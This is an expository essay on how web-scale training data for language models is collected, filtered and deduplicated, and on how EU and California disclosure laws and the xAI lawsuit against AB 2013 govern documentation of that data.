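The phone-call firm can question its plan because it decides what to record. A company that trains a general-purpose language model usually starts from text that other people wrote for their own purposes and someone else has already collected. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a small nonprofit whose archive of web pages goes back to 2008. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) reports that the archive held more than 9.5 petabytes by early 2024.

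A review before collection seems to come too late, because the crawler copied the pages before anyone had chosen a use for them, so a reviewer has no stated objective to check. The company that trains the model didn't choose the pages, and nobody could read them all. FineWeb, a dataset made from Common Crawl, has 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). One person reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need more than 80,000 years to read it. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues consider it infeasible to document every page of a crawl.

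All of this is true of the raw crawl, but developers train on a version that has been cut down and mixed with other data. The rules for doing this are written before training begins, and a reviewer can read them in an afternoon.

### How 96 crawls became FineWeb

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, explain how they built the dataset from 96 of Common Crawl's snapshots.

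| Step | Tokens left | What the team had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the text, then drop adult sites, pages that don't seem to be in English, and repetitive text | 36 trillion | Which sites to block, and how sure to be that a page is in English |
| Remove near-copies within each crawl | 20 trillion | How alike two pages must be |
| Apply rules of thumb, such as dropping pages where 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation | 15 trillion | Which signs of a bad page to trust |
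| For a smaller version, FineWeb-Edu, keep only "educational" pages | 1.3 trillion | What counts as educational |

Removing copies sounds like housekeeping, but it needs a definition too. The team's software takes every run of five consecutive words on a page and turns the runs into 112 numbers, in 14 groups of eight. If two pages share all eight numbers in any group, the software treats them as duplicates and keeps one at random. Each number matches with a probability equal to the overlap s, the share of the two pages' five-word runs that appear on both. The chance that two pages count as duplicates is therefore

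1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is about 77% when the overlap is 75%, and only 5% when it is 50%.

The team expected that removing duplicates across all 96 crawls at once would help more than removing them within each crawl. But the stricter method, which left 4 trillion tokens, barely improved the models trained on them. In one old crawl, the tenth of the text that was kept had more advertisements and lists of keywords than the text that was removed. Planning alone would probably not have predicted this, and the team learned it by experiment. Over the whole project, it trained more than 70 small models on different versions of the data, which took about 80,000 hours of computing on high-end chips.

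Some makers of web-scale data already run pilots, which cost far more than the phone-call firm's. Penedo and colleagues compared versions of their dataset mainly by scores on eight benchmarks, most of them tests of knowledge or common sense. This weakens the claim that general-purpose data has no objective to review. Anyone choosing between two versions of a dataset needs a measure, and that measure serves as an objective even if no one calls it that. A reviewer can ask whether the eight benchmarks cover what people will use the model for.

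### Which pages the crawler fetches

Common Crawl's main engineer told Baack that the archive covers a very small part of the web. To decide which sites to visit and how thoroughly, Common Crawl uses harmonic centrality, a score that is high when many other sites can reach a site through few links.

Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, checked this policy from inside the Common Crawl Foundation. Across 5.7 million hosts (roughly, websites), how fully the crawler had covered a host was almost unrelated to how many of its pages passed a common quality filter (correlation −0.08, where 0 means no relation). Ostendorff estimates that each crawl leaves out tens of millions of pages that would have passed, many of them from national and regional news publishers and scholarly repositories. Addresses ending in .uk account for 23% of the missing pages but 6% of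 the hosts.

Ostendorff doesn't regard this as a defect, because Common Crawl set out to sample the web broadly for many kinds of user, not to collect training data for language models. A crawler built to collect training data could fetch three pages from each host, score them, and fetch more from the hosts that scored well. In simulations, this method collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth.

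This proposal is well suited to early review because nobody has run such a crawler at full scale. "High-quality" here means only that a classifier gave the page a high score, and classifiers disagree. One gave the typical non-English host 0.29 out of 1 and the typical English host 0.0005, while another gave them 0.37 and 0.49. The choice of classifier could therefore decide which languages the crawler collects. Ostendorff warns that such a policy might reduce the variety of languages and regions, and suggests reserving part of the budget for broader exploration. A later team can recover a page from the archive if a filter rejected it after collection, but not if the crawler never fetched it.

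Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also run their own crawlers, so they control the collection of the pages these crawlers gather. Orr (2026) points out in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that outsiders don't know how the crawlers choose pages.

### What a filter counts as educational

A quality filter is a classification scheme with two categories, keep and discard, so its makers face the same questions as the makers of a hate speech dataset. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) argues that filtering is a value judgement that developers often treat as neutral. It tested one filter on articles from US high school newspapers and found that the filter favoured writers from urban areas, larger schools, and places with better-educated residents and more expensive homes.

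For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues gave a language model, Llama 3, written instructions to score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The instructions focused on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, because otherwise the model might favour highly technical pages. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these scores and used it to rate all of FineWeb. Pages scoring at least 3 went into FineWeb-Edu.

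This is a chain of proxies like CarCorp's. The team wanted text that makes a model more capable, and selected text that a small model predicted a large model would call suitable for schoolchildren. With the same amount of training, this text raised scores on the team's chosen benchmarks, from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, which consists of school science questions.

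But the filter also responds to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026), a language model rewrote 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6 or 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. When students scored 100 pages by the original instructions, they gave 0.77 points less on average than the language model. Those pages came from the ones whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for other pages.

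*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a filter that associated short texts with quality because its examples of good text happened to be shorter than its examples of bad text.

### What happens when the threshold moves

Changing the cut-off score can greatly change the make-up of a dataset. With a threshold of 2 instead of 3, the educational filter keeps 5.4 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). Suppose that 10% of FineWeb is personal stories, such as blog posts about living with an illness, and that 15% of this text scores at least 2 and 1% scores at least 3. These three percentages are invented, but the token totals are real.

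| Threshold | All text kept | Personal stories kept | Personal stories as a share of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 10% |
| 2 | 5.4 trillion | 0.225 trillion | 4.2% |
| 3 | 1.3 trillion | 0.015 trillion | 1.2% |

The new share of personal stories is the old share multiplied by the fraction of personal stories the filter keeps and divided by the fraction of all text it keeps. Nobody decided to remove personal stories, but at the higher threshold the training data contains one-ninth as many as the same amount of unfiltered text.

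In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans use. Their software classified about 300 of every million documents in FineWeb as African American Language, but only 9 of every million in FineWeb-Edu. A document classified this way was therefore about 30 times less likely than the average one to pass the FineWeb-Edu filter.

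The software makes many mistakes, though. When native speakers checked texts from another web dataset, C4, they found features of the language in only 45% of those the software had given a probability of 50 to 60%, and in 23% of those above 90%. Many of the errors were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which an educational filter should reject, so the true effect could be much smaller. Adding more such text wouldn't necessarily help either. The annotators thought about half of the C4 texts that did have the features were probably not by native speakers, and some of these texts came from companies' social media accounts.

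Deas and colleagues also gave 16 filters equal numbers of texts in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans, using the same software to pick the texts. Thirteen filters were more likely to discard the African American Language texts. Two of the three exceptions were filters that used Wikipedia as an example of good writing, though most reviewers would have guessed the opposite.

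A reviewer should run the filter on a sample before anyone sets the threshold. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of chip time, so scoring a random thousandth would take about six hours. *Organize the Web* (2025) labelled a 200-billion-token dataset by topic and format, so reviewers can see what each filter removes.

### What developers leave out, and what they repeat

Some decisions concern whole sites, which can publish a file called robots.txt listing what crawlers may not fetch. Common Crawl obeys this file at the time of the crawl, but many sites added restrictions later. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers looked up each site's rules as of January 2025. If a site refused crawling by then, they removed its pages going back to 2013. If they couldn't find a robots.txt file, they treated the pages as available.

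Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how excluding pages from websites that refuse crawlers affects model performance. This removed 8% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu. Models trained from scratch with and without those pages averaged 42.5% and 42.8% respectively on ten general tests, effectively a tie. Also removing 1,158 news publishers made almost no difference, but performance suffered in biomedicine, where several major publishers refuse crawlers. These models were small, and larger ones might lose more or less.

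News may have mattered so little partly because other sites republish it. Republishing also makes the refusals less effective, since some New York Times text stayed in the filtered data as copies on other sites. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), about a Dutch dataset, adds that site owners can refuse in other machine-readable ways, which no available crawling tool detects reliably.

Developers also decide how often a model sees each source. In the Pile, an early collection of 22 datasets, Wikipedia appeared up to three times, according to *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025). The proportions can also change during training. In *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the developers kept the top 50% of pages by educational score in one phase and only the top 35% in the next. A single rule may not suit every subject. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates that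 one set of filters would have removed 80 to 88% of the web text on mathematics, code and science, and its developers filtered each subject separately.

Web pages are only part of the training data. OpenAI's public disclosure, which Orr summarises, also lists licensed datasets, synthetic data (text that models generate), data labelled by people, and data from users. Companies make or order much of this. They choose the prompts for synthetic text, sign the licences and set the terms under which users' conversations are used for training.

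Data that people write or rate is closest to the phone-call firm's, because it doesn't exist until a requester sends out instructions. Developers pay people to write good answers or to pick the better of two. One rater told to choose "the more helpful answer" for someone with chest pain might pick a long, calm explanation, while another might pick the one that says to call an ambulance. A pilot with a few dozen such questions would reveal this disagreement, and the raters could object to the wording before the company orders 100,000 judgements.

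### Collections that began with a plan

BigScience, an international research collaboration that ran from 2021 to 2022, tried to settle many of these questions first, treating data governance as part of the project. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes the resulting 1.6 terabytes of text in 59 languages, which the project used to train its model BLOOM. Contributors chose and documented many of the sources. For the web pages, native speakers of each language used a visual tool to set filter thresholds, such as how much repetition to allow. Contributors also adapted the list of words used to identify pornographic spam, with instructions to avoid general terms about sexuality.

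*FineWeb2* (2025) handles the same problem mostly with statistics, because it aims to cover every language. Some limits, such as a minimum of 50 words per page, are the same for all languages. Its makers adjust others, such as average word length, by formula, and they choose between formulas by training models on the resulting data. This scales much better than asking speakers, but a formula can't detect that a word on the spam list is also an ordinary medical term.

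More recent projects start from a rule about licences. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes 8 terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources that are in the public domain or under open licences. The team left out sources whose licence labels they couldn't trust, since people often repost copyrighted work under a false licence. For web text, they used software to search 52 crawls for licence notices, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those whose licence covered all their content. They also chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. People can therefore review web data in advance if they look at sites instead of individual pages.

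To measure the effect of the plan, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models on several datasets. The model trained on their dataset beat those trained on other openly licensed collections on every test, and it had the highest score of any model on two tests of academic knowledge. The model trained on FineWeb did best on most of the other tests, by a wide margin on everyday common sense. The researchers suggest the gap arose because their own sources contain few personal blogs, tutorials or pages about hobbies and sports. Academics and governments often publish under open licences, while people who write about their hobbies mostly don't, so the copyright rule also determined whose writing went into the dataset.

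At a larger scale, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size with similar amounts of training. Training it on 2 trillion tokens meant repeating some sources up to 16 times. A newer model of similar size, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. So planned data can support a decent small model, but it is unclear whether there is enough of it for the largest ones.

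Less openly licensed or public-domain text is available in languages other than English. *Common Corpus* (2025) is about as large as the Common Pile and covers more languages, partly by including books whose copyright has expired. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) contains 154.56 billion tokens of German from 41 openly licensed sources, which makes it about 1% of the size of FineWeb.

### How practitioners choose

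Most teams don't work like this. For *Emerging Data Practices* (2025), Alvarado Garcia, Candello and colleagues interviewed 25 people who handle data at three stages of language model development. According to Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, two of whom worked on both studies, the interviewees followed recommendations that were still taking shape among developers and made choices that "primarily ensured scale and cost-effectiveness" rather than careful documentation.

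*Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development* (Qian, Reif and Kahng, 2024) is a smaller study based on interviews with ten practitioners at Google. The practitioners considered data quality the top priority but didn't agree on what it was, and they checked it by intuition or with code they wrote themselves. A team that hasn't defined quality will probably adopt whatever a popular filter measures.

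Copying a tested recipe saves a team thousands of hours of computing, but it also affects people who have no part in the decision. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares the views of practitioners and the public on training without consent. It suggests that practitioners may see finding and contacting rights holders as a burden. Members of the public may doubt that better products justify companies profiting from unpaid work.

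### Taking over somebody else's objective

Most teams reuse data, so reviewers have to check whether the original objective fits the new use. Even in red teaming, where people try to provoke a model into harmful answers, some practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reuse existing datasets. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, found little evidence that model builders reflect on the implications of relying on Common Crawl.

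Developers who reuse a dataset also inherit choices made for its original objective. C4, the dataset in which Deas and colleagues checked their software, is an example. Its makers built it from a single 2019 crawl and discarded every page containing a word from a list of "bad words". Other developers later mixed C4 into their own data, including the data for Llama 1. The filter removed about 8% of all documents, but 37% of those that the software had assigned to African American Language. It also removed many texts that native speakers found offensive or stereotyped, so it partly worked as intended. Such filtering may suit a homework helper, but it suits the phone-call firm less, because frightened people swear and a model that has seen few pages with swearing may misinterpret them.

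A reviewer of reused data should look at what earlier teams removed as well as what is left. FineWeb-Edu's published scoring instructions, for example, show that its makers had schoolchildren in mind. The reviewer should also recheck permissions, because a site that allowed crawlers in 2016 may refuse them now, and Kandpal and colleagues point out that an open licence on a web collection doesn't cover the documents inside it. If the data fall short, the team can choose another version, add what is missing or narrow the claim it makes for the model.

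### How far the objection holds

The objection is right about individual pages. No developer could ask everyone who has written a blog post for permission, and sampling won't catch every harmful page. If one page in ten million contains something dangerous, a random sample of a million pages has about a 90% chance of missing it. A collection of 48 billion documents, the size that Deas and colleagues give for FineWeb, would contain nearly 5,000 such pages. Finding them requires targeted searches and later audits.

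The case against advance review is much weaker for the rules that turn a crawl into training data. People write those rules, and changing one before training costs little compared with training. Common Crawl could record what its crawler is for, the maker of a filter could define quality and publish which kinds of text the filter removes, and the company that trains the model could justify the mixture and the instructions to raters. Nobody has tested whether written reviews of this kind lead to better models. Comparisons by Fan et al. and Kandpal et al. tested the effects of particular rules, which is the information a reviewer would need.

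A firm that buys access to a finished model cannot make any of these choices. If the phone-call firm built its alerts on such a model, it could still review its own recordings and categories. But it could only test what the model had already learned by running its pilot calls through the model and checking which callers were misclassified.

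## What do laws require developers to decide, record and publish?

A firm that builds on another developer's model can't change the data behind it, but may be able to read a description of that data. The European Union has required developers of general-purpose models to publish one since August 2025, and California has required one for generative AI since January 2026. Developers write these summaries after collecting the data. Other EU rules cover earlier stages, but the public rarely sees the resulting records.

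A useful test of each duty is whether it makes developers think about purpose, collection and categories while they can still change them. A duty can fall short because it covers only the finished dataset, or because it lets developers record their early decisions after collecting the data.

| Duty | Who has it | Early decisions it covers | When the record must exist | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
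| EU data protection law, stated purpose | Anyone who collects personal data | Purpose | At collection | The people in the data |
| EU data protection law, impact assessment | Anyone planning high-risk use of personal data | Purpose, necessity, risks to the people in the data | Before the work starts | The organisation, sometimes a regulator |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Design, collection, assumptions, gaps | Before the system goes on the market | Regulators, on request |
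| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Almost none | When the model goes on the market | Everyone |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI for public use | Purpose of the datasets and of any cleaning | Before release | Everyone |

### Purposes and risks under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to requiring a stated objective. Under Article 5, organisations may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and may not later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that Article 13 also requires organisations to tell people these purposes when collecting their data.

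If the phone-call firm operated in the EU, it would therefore have to decide what the recordings were for before it could write its consent message. European data protection authorities wrote in 2013 that a purpose such as "improving users' experience", without more detail, is usually not specific enough. If the firm later decided to use the recordings to detect annoyed customers instead, it would have to ask the callers for consent again.

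Article 35 requires an organisation to assess the impact before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must describe the planned work and its purpose, consider whether the work is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and what the organisation will do about them. Where appropriate, the organisation must also seek the views of the people concerned. The firm would almost certainly need such an assessment, since it plans to record people in crisis and judge their state of mind. If the assessment showed a high risk that the firm couldn't reduce, Article 36 would require it to consult the data protection authority before starting. No other duty in the table can require an organisation to show its plan to an outsider this early.

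The assessment would cover perhaps half of the firm's one-page record, including the objective, the consent procedure and the handling of names. It would probably not show that "Is the caller distressed?" was the wrong question for annotators, because it covers risks to callers, not whether the labels measure the right thing. It would also leave out people who are missing from the data, such as a deaf person who never rings the line, because there is no recording of them for the law to protect.

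Data protection law has less effect on web-scale data. A developer that copies personal information from websites doesn't have to inform each person if that would take disproportionate effort. "Training a general-purpose model" is also a much looser purpose than "recognising callers who need a crisis team". The EU is considering amendments to the GDPR that may make the rules more accommodating to AI development.

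### Article 10: assumptions about what the data measure

Article 10 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or policing. The Act also lists recognising emotions and classifying emergency calls as high-risk uses, so the phone-call firm's system would probably count as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers to follow data governance practices suited to the system's purpose, and it lists what these practices must address.

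| What Article 10 covers | What the phone-call firm would record |
|---|---|
| Design choices | Three annotators label each call, with one answer per call |
| How the data were collected, where they came from and, for personal data, the original purpose | Calls from its own line and the partner helpline, recorded to train this system |
| Assumptions, especially about what the data are supposed to measure and represent | People with helpline experience can recognise danger from a recording |
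| Whether enough suitable data are available | At least 300 calls that a counsellor would transfer |
| Possible biases, and gaps in the data | Few callers over 75, and no deaf callers |

This comes close to legally requiring a pre-collection review. The requirement in the third row would have made the developers of the care-management algorithm write down their assumption that cost measured need, and a reviewer could then have disagreed with it.

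The weakness is that providers can wait to finish their technical documentation until just before the system goes on the market, which may be two years after collection. The firm could record its calls, train its model, and then write plausible assumptions to match. Article 17 partly makes up for this by requiring providers to have written procedures for managing data, including collecting it. But these procedures describe how a company usually works, so a regulator would still need dated records to find out what the firm believed before it recorded the first call.

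Article 10 also requires the data themselves to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Shen and colleagues think this wording makes the requirement difficult, but not impossible, to apply. They also argue that nobody can judge representativeness from a description, so an auditor needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. For high-risk systems, the AI Act lets national regulators ask for access to the datasets, but customers and the people in the data have no such right.

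Providers were due to start complying in August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems like the firm's, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. One of the main reasons was that European standards bodies were late with the technical standards meant to turn the Act's general wording into something a company can check. It will therefore be a while before anyone can study whether Article 10 improves datasets.

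### Article 53: a public summary of training content

General-purpose models have separate rules. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) describes the two that concern copyright. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting site owners' opt-outs from data mining. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training.

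The European Commission issued a three-part template for the summary in July 2025. Providers first identify the model and give the rough size and types of its training data. They then list their sources, such as public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped data, they name the largest sites, generally the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Finally, they describe how they respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

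A newspaper could learn from the list of domains that a developer had scraped its site, which is more than most developers disclose voluntarily. But the template doesn't require developers to explain why they chose those sites or what their quality filters discarded. If a developer had used a filter like FineWeb-Edu's, a reader of the summary might never learn that it strongly selected for text suitable for schoolchildren.

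Kochetkov argues that the duty to publish a summary of training data suits regulators better than authors. A scholar can't inspect the training data to check whether a developer respected an opt-out. The only routine source of information is the summary, which doesn't list individual works.

ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reported in March that only four providers had published the required summary, all of them for small or open-source models. Providers have until August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, so some of the missing summaries weren't yet due. The later deadline doesn't cover models that large developers have released since then. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* says that developers used to disclose more, but became secretive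 to keep a competitive advantage and avoid liability.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013, which became law in September 2024, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their own websites before they make a generative AI system, or a substantial update to one, publicly available to Californians. The law has no minimum company size and also covers free systems (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It also applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune someone else's model (Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal, 2026, *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*). Systems used solely for security, for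 flying aircraft, or for national defence are exempt.

*California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces the twelve topics that the summary must cover. They fall into three groups.

| What the topics concern | Topics |
|---|---|
| How and when the developer got the data | Sources or owners; whether the developer bought or licensed the data; period of collection; date of first use |
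| What the data contain | Number of data points; types of data points; material under copyright, trademark or patent; personal information; aggregate consumer information; use of synthetic data |
| Reasons | How the datasets further the system's intended purpose; whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose |

Two of the twelve topics therefore concern reasons, and a developer could answer them well by explaining, for example, that it removed pages without much punctuation because most of them were lists of products. For labeled data, "types of data points" means the types of labels, so a reader could also learn a dataset's categories, but not the rules for applying them.

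Developers can write all of this after they have collected and filtered the data, and often have to. AB 2013 covers systems released since January 2022, including some whose developers finished collecting and filtering years before the law existed. Developers who kept no record of their reasons would have to reconstruct them.

Earlier drafts of AB 2013 would have required more. Shen and colleagues trace how the bill changed as industry groups objected that it was vague, technically difficult and a threat to trade secrets. Legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary", allowed general ranges for their size, and limited the bill to generative AI. The phone-call firm would have no duty under AB 2013, because its system sorts calls rather than generating content and the public wouldn't use it.

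### What OpenAI and Google published

OpenAI's short document lists only broad kinds of data, such as public, licensed, user and synthetic data. According to Popular AI, it also says collection began around 2018. OpenAI says it tries to "reduce the amount of personal information in our training datasets" and that users can opt out of having their data used for training.

A ChatGPT user can learn from the document that OpenAI may train on their conversations and that they can refuse. They can also infer that some personal information remains in the data, since OpenAI claims only to reduce the amount. They can't find out which websites OpenAI copied or what it filters out. Orr adds that the document doesn't explicitly tell copyright holders whether their work is in the data.

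Google wrote one brief statement for all its generative AI, from advertising tools to YouTube and Gemini. Shen and colleagues find it vague but more direct than OpenAI's on two points. Google acknowledges that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright", and that some contain personal or aggregate consumer information. Because the statement covers so many products, Gemini users can't tell which parts apply to Gemini.

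The California legislature wanted people to be able to make informed choices about AI products. But a nurse who wants a chatbot trained on medical journals can't identify one from either company's broad groups, which don't separate journals from forum posts about home remedies. Comparing companies doesn't help either. The technical documentation for a model from the French company Mistral, quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, lists public internet data, licensed datasets, synthetic data and user data, which are almost the same groups as OpenAI's.

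Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who suspects that a developer trained on one of their drawings. The summary might name a dataset and a collection period for the illustrator to check, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

Shen and colleagues consider Anthropic's document the most detailed of the three they read. It attempts to cover every required topic and describes some of the company's methods for acquiring and processing data. But they conclude that none of the three is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change how developers work.

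Developers have a financial reason to be vague about their training data, since an admission about copyrighted books could help an author sue. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, and the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A court might count many violations for one missing summary, but a company would still probably fear a copyright lawsuit more. California's Department of Justice has requested money to monitor and enforce the law.

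### xAI's challenge

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted a limited summary that it said contained no trade secrets. It then asked the court to suspend enforcement during the case.

xAI argued in its motion that the law would take its property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. It said that information about its datasets is a trade secret, which the law would destroy by making it public. A rival that knew where Grok's data came from could collect the same data. xAI also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak, and that the law is too vague to follow because it doesn't define "dataset" and its list of topics is not exhaustive.

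Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he found xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement and so could sue. He also accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, but xAI had acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap, and it had not claimed that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Describing a secret precisely enough to protect it would have required xAI to reveal some of it, although courts can keep such evidence sealed.

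The speech argument came closer to succeeding, and it depends on how strictly a court examines the law.

- Under the strictest test, which xAI wants, California would have to show a compelling interest and a rule that fits it tightly.
- Under an intermediate test for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- Under the most lenient test, the state may require statements that are purely factual and uncontroversial, as long as they are justified and not too burdensome.

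The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech because people can use them to choose between products, so he applied the intermediate test. He thought it implausible that no consumer could use information about training data. But he found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law demands too much.

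The actual summaries could therefore be used as evidence against the law. If they are as uninformative as Shen and colleagues believe, it is harder to argue that they help anyone choose. Requiring more detail could fix this, but it would strengthen the claim about trade secrets.

On appeal, xAI argued that California had offered no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", which the lower court had called insufficient, MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reported in May. California replied that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems and judge where biases might come from, and that xAI still hadn't identified a specific secret. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which defends free speech, sided with California. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) presents transparency laws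 as a way to break large companies' monopoly on information about their systems.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so developers still have to comply. It will decide only whether to suspend the law for now.

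It could still matter for other laws. LawAI, a research institute, argues that accepting xAI's narrow view of which disclosures qualify for the lenient test would call into question California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to publish safety information. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports similar worries among legal experts. In another case in November, the same court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on reporting indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

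The case also affects any future duty to publish objectives and assumptions. A statement such as "we believe that these labels measure distress" is closer to an opinion than to a fact like the number of documents in a dataset. A company required to publish such a statement could more easily argue that the state was making it speak on a contested subject.

### Three gaps between disclosure and change

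Shen and colleagues, three of whom helped create an index that scores developers on transparency, identify three ways data disclosure rules can fail.

The first is a mismatch between a rule's goal and what developers must disclose. Someone who wants to know whether their name is in the training data needs to search the data or have somebody search it for them. No law that Shen and colleagues examined requires developers to offer this. If developers disclose only that the data contain personal information, that person still can't tell whether their own name is included. There can also be a mismatch when the goal is a fair model, because a representative dataset isn't sufficient for one. It isn't necessary either, since developers can reduce bias during training even if the data are skewed.

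The second gap is enforcement. Supporters of data disclosure often cite nutrition labels as a model, but the US Food and Drug Administration found in 1994 that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court orders against misleading labels. Disclosures about training data are harder to check than vitamin content, which a laboratory can measure, because nobody can tell from a finished model whether its makers obtained consent or paid annotators what they claimed.

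The third gap is that disclosure may not lead to better behaviour. Few people read long disclosures, and consumers can't switch to a better alternative if every developer trains on most of the web. Companies may also find it easiest to over-report. When US law required food labels to declare sesame, more products began to list it, because a company is less likely to be punished for declaring an allergen that isn't there than for missing one that is. Google's "may include" could work the same way, because it protects Google however many copyrighted books a dataset contains.

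Shen and colleagues support this mostly with comparisons to disclosure rules for food, home loans and privacy. They wrote when AB 2013 had just taken effect, so they could show that the first summaries were vague but not that the law will fail. They still favour disclosure rules that have one clear goal, a standard format and a responsible agency, and that are useful to journalists and researchers who can interpret the disclosures for everyone else. The EU's template and the Commission's powers meet some of these conditions, whereas AB 2013 has no standard format and names no agency.

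### Do developers that promise more disclose more?

Direct measurements are scarce. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Shen's co-authors worked on, found in December 2025 that training data remained among the most opaque parts of AI development. Orr notes that companies were particularly opaque about how they had acquired the data and about its characteristics. Neither law could be enforced at that point, so the finding serves mainly as a baseline.

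In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models were more open. The researchers, who work for the German state-owned company Bundesdruckerei, wanted to help public bodies choose language models. They scored the public documentation of 39 models on 21 questions drawn from the EU's requirements, for a maximum of 42 points.

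| | Signatories (18 models) | Non-signatories (21 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Total score, out of 42 | 27.6 | 26.3 |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Computing power and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |

The signatories' small lead came almost entirely from documenting how customers may use the models, which companies selling access need to do anyway. They did worse on training data. Only seven of the 39 models had full documentation of how their makers had selected and prepared the data, and about half had no documentation of measures against unsuitable data.

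This doesn't rule out that signing the code had an effect. The 18 models came from just four companies, and the non-signatories included more research groups that publish their models openly. Several of the models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2, date from 2024, before the code existed. A fair test would compare the same companies' models from before and after they signed.

The top score, 38, went to the larger version of Apertus, the Swiss model whose developers removed pages from sites that now refuse crawlers. They designed it from the start to comply with the AI Act. This is only one model, but its score suggests that complete documentation is feasible for a developer that plans for it early.

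### What is in the data, and why

Orr thinks that better compliance would not solve the main problem. Even if developers listed every source accurately, readers would not know why they had chosen those sources, what they had rejected, or how anyone could have objected. Teams improvise and change their minds as they build datasets, but the documentation written afterwards makes this look like a tidy sequence of steps in which no other choice was possible.

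A summary of C4 could truthfully state that the developer "filtered the data for offensive content". To object effectively, readers would also need to know that the "bad words" filter was a list of words, that it removed texts classified as African American Language far more often than other texts, and whether anyone had considered an alternative.

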